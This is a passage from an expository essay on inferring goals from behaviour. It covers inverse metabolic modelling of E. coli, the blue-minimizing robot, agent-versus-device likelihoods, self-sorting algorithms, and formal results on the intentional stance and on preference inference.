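They illustrate it with a network that has one chemical, A, and S = [1, 2, −1]. The first reaction makes one molecule of A, the second makes two, and the third uses one up. For fluxes x₁, x₂ and x₃, the balance condition is x₁ + 2x₂ = x₃. No flux can be negative, and x₃ can be at most 3. On a graph of x₁ against x₂, the possible states fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1.5). On its longest edge, where x₁ + 2x₂ = 3, the cell processes A as fast as it can.

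Suppose the measured state is x₁ = 1.4 and x₂ = 0.7, just inside that edge. invFBA returns c = (1/3, 2/3), which is perpendicular to the edge. The measured state scores 1.4/3 + 1.4/3 = 0.93, and the best possible score is 1. No other weights that sum to 1 give a smaller gap between the two scores. The weights have to sum to a fixed number because otherwise c = (0, 0) would fit perfectly, since every state would score 0.

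Even here, the goal can be described in more than one way. The balance condition requires x₁/3 + 2x₂/3 to equal x₃/3, so the cell makes exactly as much A as it uses up, and it could be trying to maximize either amount.

The result also depends on how the method treats a state that is not quite optimal. Another method finds the corner nearest to the measured state and works out which objectives would favour it. For this cell, the nearest corner by a small margin is (0, 0), where no reaction runs, and the objectives that favour it penalise both ways of making A. This method therefore infers that the cell's goal is to do nothing, whereas the other infers that its goal is to process A as fast as possible.

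In a realistic network, many objectives usually fit the data equally well. invFBA chooses among them by minimising the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to leave few reactions in the objective. This preference for simple goals is built into the method rather than derived from the data.

### A test with a known objective

Zhao and colleagues first ran a known-reward test. They took a model of *E. coli*'s whole metabolic network, made it maximise growth on glucose, succinate or glycerol, and gave the resulting fluxes to invFBA. In all three cases, invFBA recovered growth as the objective. It also recovered two other objectives they had chosen, which were to minimise glucose uptake at a fixed growth rate and to maximise the flux through ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy.

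They then calculated how far each weight could vary without spoiling the fit, and growth turned out to have rivals on every food. On succinate, the objective "take up as much succinate as possible" fitted exactly as well. This makes sense, because succinate was the nutrient that limited growth, and a cell cannot grow as fast as possible without taking up as much of it as it can. Zhao and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of linear models of metabolism and not a weakness of their algorithm. (Reward functions in IRL have a similar ambiguity.)

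Using several foods helps only partly. When the medium contains only glucose, the succinate objective is compatible with anything the cell does. But the objective "take up as much of the limiting nutrient as possible" would fit the cell's behavior on all three foods. One way to separate uptake from growth would be to provide plenty of succinate but too little nitrogen. A cell maximizing growth could leave the surplus succinate alone, while one maximizing succinate uptake would keep taking it up.

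Noise made the original objective much harder to recover. Zhao and colleagues added noise by moving the simulated fluxes randomly away from the optimum, while keeping every chemical in balance. With almost no noise, growth could still have nearly all the weight in the inferred objective. This maximum weight fell as the noise increased, dropping sharply when the noise was between 1% and 10% of the overall size of the fluxes. Above 10%, they could no longer recover the original objective from the fluxes.

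Real measurements may well be this noisy. Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, list how cells divide material at ten branch points in the network. For cells with plenty of glucose and oxygen, the standard deviation was about 3% to 8% of the measured value at most of the active branch points, and nearly half of it at one. The comparison is rough, because these are errors in ratios and not in the fluxes as a whole.

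### After 50,000 generations

Richard Lenski's laboratory evolved E. coli in the same glucose medium for 50,000 generations, so if any bacteria maximise growth on glucose, these should. Zhao and colleagues applied invFBA to fluxes that Harcombe and colleagues (2013) had measured in the evolved strains and their ancestor. Infinitely many objectives fitted each strain's fluxes, but growth alone did not fit those of any strain, including the ancestor.

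This is weaker evidence against growth than it seems. In the simulations, noise reduced the largest possible weight on growth even though growth was the true objective. So measurement error could rule out "growth alone" for a real cell that was maximising growth.

The word "growth" is also misleading here. As Schuetz and colleagues point out, FBA's equations do not include time, so maximising the biomass reaction maximises the amount of new cell material per unit of food, not the speed of growth. All of Lenski's strains evolved to take up glucose faster, which largely explains why they grew faster. Harcombe and colleagues found that the strains' metabolism had moved away from the efficiency that FBA predicts. The strains could therefore have evolved to grow faster while making less new cell material from the same amount of food.

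Zhao and colleagues also found two groups of strains. The ancestor and five evolved strains released little acetate, a partly processed form of their food, for each unit of glucose they took up. The others released much more, and one released it almost half as fast as it took up glucose. The two groups of evolved strains took up glucose at nearly the same average rate, 14.8 and 15.3 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, so the second group does not seem to have traded efficiency for speed. Zhao and colleagues think that faster uptake overwhelmed the enzymes that process glucose, and that only some populations then adapted those enzymes. They interpret the efficient strains as maximising respiration more strongly, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that, for a given weight on growth, the largest weight on respiration that fitted was lower for those strains.

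An earlier evolution experiment gave more support to growth as an objective. Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) reported that *E. coli* evolving in the laboratory reached the optimal growth that FBA had predicted. Feist and Palsson call this a direct experimental test of growth as an objective. The prediction could have failed, so its success is better evidence than fitting an objective to existing data. But the strains had to evolve to reach the optimum, so the cells at the start were not maximising growth in those conditions. Feist and Palsson add that objectives tested in this way are "man-made", since the experimenter imposes the selection pressure.

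The two experiments may be compatible. Harcombe and colleagues concluded that FBA predicts evolution better when a strain starts further from the optimum.

### Eleven candidates

Another way to look for the cell's objective is to test a list of plausible ones. Schuetz and colleagues used a network of 98 reactions to compare the predictions of eleven objectives with fluxes measured in six growth conditions. They tried each objective alone and with various extra constraints, making 99 combinations. No single objective fitted every condition.

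| Condition | Objectives that fitted best without extra constraints |
|---|---|
| Plenty of glucose, with oxygen or nitrate | ATP per unit of flux |
| Plenty of glucose, with neither | All the main candidates fitted about equally |
| Glucose or ammonium in short supply | ATP or biomass per unit of glucose |

"ATP per unit of flux" is the flux that supplies ATP divided by the sum of the squares of all the fluxes. The denominator is a proxy for how much enzyme the cell needs, so the objective favours producing ATP with little enzyme. When nutrients were scarce, the objective was almost useless unless the researchers added other constraints.

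Acetate production was one of the main ways to distinguish the candidate objectives. With plenty of glucose and oxygen, the cells turned about 58% of their acetyl-CoA, a central intermediate, into acetate, although respiring it would have given them more energy. Only maximizing ATP per unit of flux predicted this without added constraints.

But the other objectives could also predict acetate if Schuetz and colleagues limited how much oxygen the cell could take up. For ATP per unit of glucose, a limit of up to about 15 millimoles per gram per hour was enough, which is around the highest maximum uptake rate found in experiments. For biomass, the limit had to be 5 to 7, which is unrealistically low. A cell that releases acetate might therefore be economising on enzymes, or its goal might be to make as much ATP per unit of glucose as possible, but it can't use oxygen fast enough. The roundworms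 without AFD neurons also made it hard to tell a goal from an inability. Measurements of oxygen uptake make the biomass explanation implausible, but they don't decide between the other two.

It is also unclear whether the cell's goal changes when food runs short. When glucose is plentiful, wasting some does little harm and enzymes are the greater burden, but waste matters more when glucose is scarce. A single objective that accounted for both waste and enzymes might give different best responses in the two situations.

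*Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, a review of this field by Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran (2025), describes another test of listed candidates. Knorr and colleagues (2007) used Bayesian statistics to compare five objectives for *E. coli* growing on succinate: maximizing growth rate, minimizing nutrient uptake, maximizing ATP production, minimizing ATP production, and minimizing "redox potential". Minimizing redox potential was the most probable objective. It means running the reactions that load electrons onto carrier molecules as little as possible. Its probability is relative to the other four candidates, so the test could not have selected an objective that was not on the list.

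When Schuetz and colleagues tried the redox objective on their own data, it did considerably worse than most of the others. They saw no direct contradiction. An objective can correctly predict how fast a cell grows and what it takes up and releases, yet give the wrong fluxes inside the cell, because many internal flux patterns produce the same external result. Their cells also grew on glucose rather than succinate.

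### Three objectives at once

*Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (Schuetz, 2012) reports a larger comparison, which tested 54 single objectives against 44 measured sets of fluxes from *E. coli*. Five of the objectives were consistent with the data in some conditions. No pair of these five described all the measurements adequately, but a set of three did: maximizing ATP per unit of food, maximizing biomass per unit of food, and minimizing total flux.

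The cell cannot achieve the best value of all three objectives at once. The *Pareto surface* is the set of states in which it can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another. With each objective scaled from 0 to 1, all 44 measurements were within 0.025 of this surface, much closer than random sets of fluxes. Cells in different conditions were on different parts of the surface, so one description covered conditions that had seemed to need different objectives.

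The description predicts less, however, because every point on the surface is best under some ranking of the trade-offs. An observer who knows the three objectives can predict that the cell will balance them efficiently, but not which balance it will reach.

The cells were also slightly below the surface. Schuetz and his colleagues suggested that this shortfall lets the cell switch easily to another food. They calculated that a cell exactly on the surface would have to change its fluxes more when conditions changed. An observer who knew only the three objectives would treat the shortfall as error and model the cell with a lower β.

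To test this, they used an *E. coli* population that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. It had split into two types, one that switched quickly to acetate but grew slowly on glucose, and one that did the opposite. They predicted that the fast switchers' fluxes would differ less between the two foods than the ancestor's did, and measurements on 15 clones confirmed this. But the slow switchers, which had evolved in the same environment, needed larger adjustments than the ancestor. Easy switching is therefore at best an objective of some cells in that population.

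### By-products that look like goals

Zhao and colleagues also applied invFBA to another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, growing on lactate. They used fluxes that earlier work had estimated from gene activity at successive times. The largest weight that pyruvate secretion could have in the objective rose and fell with the amount of pyruvate the cells released. Taken literally, this result is consistent with the bacterium having a goal of releasing pyruvate at certain hours.

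They warn against reading it that way because the pyruvate may be the result of *overflow metabolism*, in which a cell takes in food faster than it can process it and releases the excess half-processed. A version of the method that looked for the fewest non-zero weights returned biomass at every time point, so the data allowed a large weight on pyruvate but did not require one.

A method of this kind is prone to the mistake because it infers that the cell wants whatever is as high as the rest of the network allows. The succinate objective fits because the cell must take up succinate to grow, and pyruvate secretion may fit because rapid feeding forces the pyruvate out. Waste heat posed the same risk for the proposal to infer an *E. coli* cell's goals from the effects of its proteins.

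*E. coli*'s acetate is probably another example. Maximizing acetate per unit of food was one of the five single objectives that fitted some conditions in Schuetz's 2012 paper. But in the 2007 data, cells with a limited supply of glucose released no measurable acetate, and some of Lenski's evolved strains released no more per unit of glucose than their ancestor did, despite feeding faster. Both facts suggest that acetate is an overflow by-product. A more direct test would be to give cells that release acetate more of the enzymes that process its precursors. The cells should then release less acetate if it is a by-product, but divert material to keep releasing it if that is a goal.

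Zhao and colleagues also caution that a large weight need not mean an important goal, because fluxes differ in size. In the usual units, growth is about 1 and glucose uptake is about 20. If both had the same weight, increasing glucose uptake by 5% would add as much to the score as doubling growth.

### Objectives without a list

Earlier inverse methods had some success too. ObjFind, which Burgard and Maranas introduced in *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* (2003), gives every reaction a "coefficient of importance". According to Lin and colleagues, the coefficients for *E. coli* were similar with and without oxygen, although the fluxes were different. One would hope for this result if a stable goal lay behind changing behaviour. But ObjFind can only assign weights to reactions already in the model, so it cannot find an objective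 that the model leaves out.

Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, designed a method called BOSS to remove this restriction. BOSS adds a new reaction to the network and works out which chemicals that reaction must use so that maximising it reproduces the measured fluxes. In a test on yeast, they removed the biomass reaction from the model, and BOSS reconstructed it almost perfectly.

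That result is less impressive than it looks. If the fluxes of all the other reactions are known, they leave a surplus of exactly the chemicals that go into biomass, and the balance condition forces the new reaction to use up that surplus. In a second, more informative test, Gianchandani and colleagues left every reaction in the model, withheld the measured flux of one reaction at a time, and checked whether BOSS's new reaction matched the one whose flux was missing. The error was about 0.0004 for biomass and 42 for the next-best match, the reaction that represents the cell's use of ATP for upkeep.

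They also reported that BOSS coped with noise of up to about 15%, because its error stayed below 1,000, compared with about 20,000 for random fluxes. But an answer with no objective, in which every coefficient was zero, had an error of 655 on the same measure.

Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi (2026), in *CellTarget*, study hamster cells that drug makers use to produce antibodies. Growth is a less plausible objective for these cells than for bacteria. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It then repeatedly predicts the fluxes, compares them with the measurements and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Unlike invFBA, it does not need a measurement of every flux.

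The predicted fluxes matched the measurements well in every condition, but the inferred objectives were unstable. For antibody-producing cells in their fast-growing phase, a model with 144 reactions put most weight on growth, antibody production and glutamine uptake. A much larger model of the same cells, fitted to the same data, put a large weight on glutamine alone. Allowing more reactions into the objective spread the weight over more of them without improving the predictions.

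Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the predictions' accuracy depends more on the network's constraints than on the objective. This is partly because they set the flux bounds from experimental measurements, which keeps the predictions near the data whatever the objective is. They describe an inferred objective as a modelling assumption that people should not mistake for the organism's literal goal.

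Lin and colleagues found no consensus on which method to prefer. They consider growth a reasonable assumption for rapidly dividing microbes and cancer cells, but not for neurons or muscle cells, which do most of their work without dividing. More precise measurements would rule out some objectives, and Monteiro and colleagues expect that data on gene activity, proteins and the energy released by each reaction would rule out others. But in the toy network, even exact measurements of the fluxes could not show whether the cell's objective is to make A or to use it up.

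## Hand-written programs

Researchers have to infer the purpose of *E. coli*'s metabolism from noisy measurements because nobody wrote it down. A short program, by contrast, has all its rules in its code, and anyone can run it in any environment. If the program's goal is still unclear, that can't be because its mechanism is unknown.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, sweeps the camera and calculates the average colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue part of the view, and continues. Someone who watched it destroy one blue object after another would probably conclude that it wants less blue in the world.

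Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object. A machine with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. The robot fires through the hologram instead, and does so on every visit. One could say that it mistakes the hologram for an object, and that *E. coli* likewise mistakes a useless attractant for food. To rule out such a mistake by the robot, Alexander gives it a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how holograms work. The robot still fires, because its program makes it shoot whatever registers as blue.

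Next he covers the camera with a lens that makes yellow look blue and blue look yellow. A machine with the goal of reducing blue would resist the lens or, if that failed, shoot at whatever looked yellow. The robot does neither. It keeps shooting at whatever looks blue, so it now destroys yellow objects.

For the thermostat, it helped to define the goal by the sensor's reading instead of the room's temperature. The equivalent goal for the robot, "less blue in the camera image", correctly predicts that it shoots at yellow objects. But a clever machine with that goal could look away or, as one commenter suggested, find a mirror and burn out its own camera. Alexander also considers a goal with an exception for holograms, but calls it overfitting. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor" and that the goal belonged to whoever commissioned it.

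Behaviour alone can't establish whether a robot has a utility function. In the comments, Wei Dai described a second robot that behaves the same way but does have one. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", since the world is not a grid of coloured cells. Reading its code would show that it represents a goal, but not which real objects the goal is about.

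The intervention test proposed by Kenton and colleagues gives yet another answer, that neither robot is an agent, although one of them has a goal written into its program. They define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. If the laser turned things blue instead of destroying them, Alexander's robot would keep firing because it makes no predictions, and Dai's would keep firing because its prediction never changes.

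### Description length

Alexander's argument relies on a few well-chosen cases. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the same contrast into a calculation, as a formal counterpart to Dennett's stances. They describe a system either as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an *agent*, which has a goal and usually chooses the best action for it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

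P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average over devices.

They tried this in a *gridworld*, a simulated floor of squares with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path that the experimenter chooses. A device is a table that gives the next move for each of 24 combinations of what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons) and which way the triangle last moved. There are about 280 trillion such tables. The calculation also allows a device to depart from its table sometimes.

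An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other moves at random, so a disastrous move is as likely as a slightly wasteful one. Under the softmax rule, which MacDermott and colleagues use in their measure, the disastrous move would be less likely. The calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1, so the observer doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

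For example, suppose the triangle is heading up an empty corridor and takes 20 more steps towards the magenta balloon, with more corridor ahead. Each step is the only best move for that goal. The agent description gives these moves a probability of 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84, where 1/4 is the prior for the magenta balloon and 1/21 is the average of (1 − ε)²⁰. The device description uses the same table entry 20 times, and its average is 6 / (21 × 22 × 23) = 1/1771. The odds are therefore about 21 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

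Message length gives another way to make the same comparison. An efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to record an outcome that a model gives probability p. The 20 moves take about 6 bits if the message names the balloon and reports no mistakes, and about 11 if it uses the table of reactions. By this standard, a goal explains something if naming it and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits than listing the reactions.

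This makes Alexander's complaint about overfitting more precise. "Fire at anything that looks blue" covers everything his robot does, while "less blue in the world" needs an exception for every shot at a hologram. These exceptions lengthen the goal until it is no shorter than the program. Description length also helps with Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of how narrowly to state a goal. A tennis player might want to win within a certain number of minutes, but the time limit belongs in the goal only if it makes the player's shots predictable enough to justify the extra words.

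### Six paths

Orseau and colleagues report each result as a *negative log likelihood*, −ln p, which is the description length in units of about 1.44 bits. Lower values are better, and a difference of one unit changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning at walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | device |
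| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, slightly |
| Changing balloons, one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| Changing balloons, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |

The odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1 for the path straight to a balloon and by almost 100,000 to 1 for the detour, although at least 15 of the detour's 66 moves must have been mistakes. Orseau and colleagues explain that the detour's balloon is hard to reach. A table limited to one square ahead describes a long route to it poorly, so the odds favour an agent despite the errors. The odds therefore don't measure how well the triangle pursues its goal.

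For the wall path, the odds are instead about 30 million to 1 in favour of a device, because a short rule about turning when there is a wall ahead describes the path well. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might still be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

For the random moves, the calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. This means little, because assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than both descriptions. The method only compares two kinds of explanation, so it cannot show that a system fits neither.

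On the last path, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to another. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. They took the idea from earlier work on how people change goals partway through a task. Goal changes must be limited, because an agent that could change its goal freely at every step would fit any path. In their model, each change lengthens the description, so only rare changes are worth including.

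### The goals on the list

The circling triangle is classed as a device partly because none of the four goals involves circling. If we add a fifth goal, "keep going round this way", each of the triangle's 25 moves is the only best move for that goal. The agent description then scores ln 5 + ln 26 = 4.87, far better than the device description's 18.01, and the odds become about 500,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, even though the triangle's behaviour hasn't changed.

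One objection is that this goal merely restates the behaviour. A prior that penalises long descriptions can account for this by assigning a weight of 2^(−L) to a goal that takes L bits to state. The circling goal is then less probable than the device explanation if it takes more than about 21 bits to state, which is less than three letters of ordinary computer text. The result therefore depends on how concisely the observer's language can express "keep going round this way".

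A few letters make no difference when the system is complicated. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. The network can play well without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the board, like Alexander's robot. But describing those reactions takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving, because the agent description must also record every move that falls short of the best play. Still, it can be well worth attributing a goal to a pure behaviour-executor. Alexander's robot is a poor candidate for this because its program is already short.

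In principle, Orseau and colleagues would replace the table of reactions with every possible program, giving shorter programs more weight. But a planner is also a program, so any agent can be rewritten as a device made of a planner and a goal. The device's description is longer than the agent's by at most the length of the planner. This puts a fixed limit on the odds in favour of an agent, however much behaviour the observer collects.

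They also suggest penalising devices for running time, since planning is slow. But the agent description is not penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the goal's length L, from 2^(−L) to 2^(−2L), though the theory does not require a factor of exactly two.

Abel and colleagues think an observer needs a further principle, and description length is a good candidate. For simple systems, though, the observer must still choose a language and decide whether to count computation.

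Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid listing goals by hand. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely the second procedure is to produce it than the first. They generated 10,000 small test worlds, each with ten states, four actions and about a million possible fixed policies, and trained a classifier to distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less. Their method still needs a prior, because the score depends on whether the random reward functions reward many states or only a few.

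Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to judging agency by behaviour at all, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They require that a system's own activity change the rules by which it transforms its inputs. Alexander's robot fails this condition, and so does a go network whose weights no longer change. They may be right about agency, but someone playing against the network should still assume that it is trying to win.

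### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unplanned abilities in programs that sort lists of numbers. One of these, *bubble sort*, goes along the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until the list is sorted. They rewrote three such programs so that each number, which they call a cell, runs its own copy of the sorting rule. In their bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. They use "goal" to mean a state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles.

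The obstacles were "frozen" cells, which did not move when their rule required it. In lists of 100 cells with one frozen cell that its neighbours could still move, bubble sort averaged zero errors over 100 runs. With three frozen cells, an average of 2.64 cells ended up out of order. All the rewritten programs made fewer errors than the traditional versions, in which one central program moves the numbers. This is good evidence that "it puts the numbers in order" is still a useful description under some conditions the programs' inventors did not plan for.

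Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", in which the list becomes less sorted for a while and then more sorted than before. In bubble sort, their score for it rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and they interpret this rise as backtracking in response to obstacles.

But whether the list backtracks depends on how one measures progress. They use the percentage of cells that are larger than their left neighbour, counting the first cell as correct. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 is 75% sorted by this measure. The rule allows only one swap, between 4 and 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and lowers the score to 50%. Two more swaps sort the list. So this list shows delayed gratification without any frozen cells.

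If we instead count all pairs of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, the total goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Bubble sort swaps only neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one wrong pair, with or without frozen cells, so by this measure it never moves away from its goal. The same is true of insertion sort, the other program whose score rose with the number of frozen cells. The finding is therefore about one way of scoring the list, which the cells' rules do not use.

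Their most surprising result came from lists in which different cells followed different rules. Cells with the same rule tended to gather together, although no rule refers to any cell's type. At the start, about half the cells had a neighbour of the same type on a given side. In a mixture of bubble sort and *selection sort*, in which a cell can jump to a distant target position, this share rose to 72% before falling back to half. In a control run, where the two "types" followed identical rules, it still peaked at 65%. The other two pairings peaked at 69% and 65%, compared with 57% and 61% in their controls. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the full rise from one half.

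Zhang and colleagues suspected that speed was the cause. Selection sort took about 1,096 swaps to sort a list, while the other two took about 2,450 and 2,480. Cells with the faster rule may reach the right area first and gather there until the slower ones arrive and separate them. To test this, they used lists in which each value appeared ten times, so that clusters could survive in a fully sorted list. The clusters lasted to the end only in pairings that included selection sort, which fits the explanation.

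Even so, they write that the cells act as though they had a strong affinity for each other, and that the clustering can "aim for" a specific value such as 69%. But the clustering fails Powers's test for a controlled variable. If someone took a finished list with repeated values and swapped equal numbers until the clusters were gone, the clusters would not come back, because no rule moves a number past an equal one. The 69% is just where the process happens to stop. If someone scrambled a finished bubble-sort list, however, the algorithm would sort it again.

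They also mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards. Depending on the pairing, the lists settled at about 38%, 43% or 74% sorted in the upward direction. An observer who inferred a list's goal from its final state might conclude that the goal was partial disorder, though every cell followed a rule for complete order.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, although the code is public. vladiim's forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* takes up an objection from the podcast episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (Hall, 2026). vladiim argues that once every number runs its own code, the experiment is about a population of simple agents rather than the classic algorithms, and that John Conway's Game of Life showed in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair criticism of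 the claim to novelty, but it doesn't rule out that the clustering is a goal.

A more serious objection is that attributing goals to a program adds nothing to its code. Zhang and colleagues accept that everything the cells do follows from their rules, but argue that predicting it often requires different concepts. The objection is right if only description length counts, because the rules are a few lines long and cover every case. But working out the final order of 100 numbers from the bubble-sort rule takes about 2,450 swaps, while anyone who knows that the list ends up sorted can write it down at once. Knowing the goal saves computation, even though it doesn't shorten the description. Saying that "the cells seek their own kind" does neither, because finding out how much they will cluster, and when, still requires running the program.

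## Any deterministic machine

In the gridworld and the sorting lists, the observer's conclusion depended on which goals they considered. A more general approach allows every goal and every set of beliefs, and assumes the observer knows exactly what a machine would do after any sequence of inputs, over as many trials as they like. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked whether such an observer could tell that the machine has a goal.

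### An imagined world for a lamp

A push-button lamp is enough to show how their framework works. The lamp has two states, off and on, and begins in the off state. At each step, it is dark if off and lit if on, and somebody either presses the button or leaves it alone. A press switches the state for the next step.

To attribute a goal to the lamp, the observer imagines a world for it, which McGregor and colleagues call a *teleo-environment*. Like the real world, this world receives the lamp's outputs and returns presses. At some steps it also produces a success signal, which the lamp never receives. The lamp's supposed goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would do better in that world. The imagined world represents what the lamp supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the lamp's real surroundings.

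This condition is far too weak on its own. In a world where success is impossible, all policies do equally well, so every machine has at least one permissible goal. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when an attribution *specifies* a machine's behaviour, meaning that the machine's policy is the only optimal one.

Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), contains the main theorem. For every deterministic policy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, there is an imagined world that specifies it. The proof constructs this world. As long as the machine does exactly what its policy prescribes, the world returns a random input at each step and, with probability 3/4, a success. After the first deviation, the world turns into "doom", where success never comes.

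In this world, the lamp has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of going n steps without a success. That chance shrinks to zero, so the lamp is certain to succeed eventually. Compare a faulty lamp that ignores the button at the first step and otherwise works normally. Half the time, somebody presses the button at that step. The faulty lamp is then dark at the second step, when it should be lit, and it can't succeed from the third step on. It fails if neither of the first two steps brought a success, so its chance of failing is

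1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32.

Any other departure from the working lamp's policy also leaves some chance of failure, however small, so no other policy is as good. The value 3/4 is arbitrary, but it has to be below 1 because if success were certain at some step, the lamp could do anything afterwards without lowering its chance of success.

The theorem lets an observer fit beliefs and desires to anything with fixed responses. The observer can say that a broken lamp never lights up because it wants to avoid doom and believes lighting up would bring it, or that Dennett's lectern stays put because it believes it would lose everything by moving.

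The theorem's converse is that no imagined world specifies a policy that uses chance. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. Being specified would therefore be a strange test for having a goal, because the lectern would pass, while the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time and *E. coli*, with its random tumbles, would fail.

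McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and think it challenges attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. That comparison can still work, but only because it limits the goals considered or makes long ones less probable.

### A helpful lamp and a spiteful one

Less contrived worlds can specify the same lamp. Suppose the lamp believes that a woman in the room wants darkness at first and presses the button whenever she changes her mind. At each step when the lamp is in the state she wants, it has some chance of success. She may also leave the house for good at any step, after which success is impossible, so even one wrong step lowers the lamp's overall chance of success. The only best policy is therefore to switch between on and off at every press.

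Suppose instead that the lamp believes she wants light at first, and that its goal is to displease her. It starts dark, which annoys her. When she changes her mind and presses the button, it lights up, which annoys her again. The lamp behaves exactly as before, but an AI serving its goal would now have to annoy the woman rather than please her.

McGregor and colleagues point out that an observer cannot infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without knowing its beliefs, or its beliefs without knowing its preferences. IRL usually avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is known and that the agent knows it too. As the roundworms without AFD neurons showed, that assumption can make a missing sense look like a strange preference.

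Over time, the beliefs attributed to an agent can also come to depend on its goal. Suppose that an agent's first step has a 0.9 probability of success, and that the agent goes to room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails. It cannot tell the rooms apart, and it needs action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y. An agent that needs only one success should always choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer could easily conclude that the agent believes it is in Y, although it is in X nine times out of ten. McGregor and colleagues prove that one can always update the beliefs attributed to an optimal agent by Bayes' rule, provided the update also assumes that the agent has not yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

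McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework only lists the permissible attributions and doesn't rank them, whereas Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt that explaining a real agent by its belief that any deviation means doom would often be fruitful, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on what an agent can compute. They also note that the framework ignores the form of beliefs. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number is 49, and such differences probably matter for explaining delays and mistakes.

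### The planner and the reward

McGregor and colleagues assume perfect choice and vary what the agent believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, instead assume that the environment is known and vary how the agent chooses. In their account, behaviour comes from a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, so it is the most general form of behaviour model.

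The observer knows the whole policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner turns it into that policy. For example, these three pairs all produce the working lamp's policy. The table gives the rewards after an odd number of presses, when the lamp is lit.

| Planner | Reward for light | Reward for dark | Result |
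|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | light |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | light |
| Ignores reward and follows the lamp's rule | 0 | 0 | light |

After an even number of presses, the rewards for light and dark swap and the lamp is dark. So the lamp may be perfectly rational, perfectly anti-rational or indifferent, and no further observation could settle which, because the observer already knows everything the lamp would do. This ambiguity is more serious than the kind that remains when the planner is known. Some of that only rescales the reward, whereas the rational and anti-rational lamps have exactly opposite reward functions.

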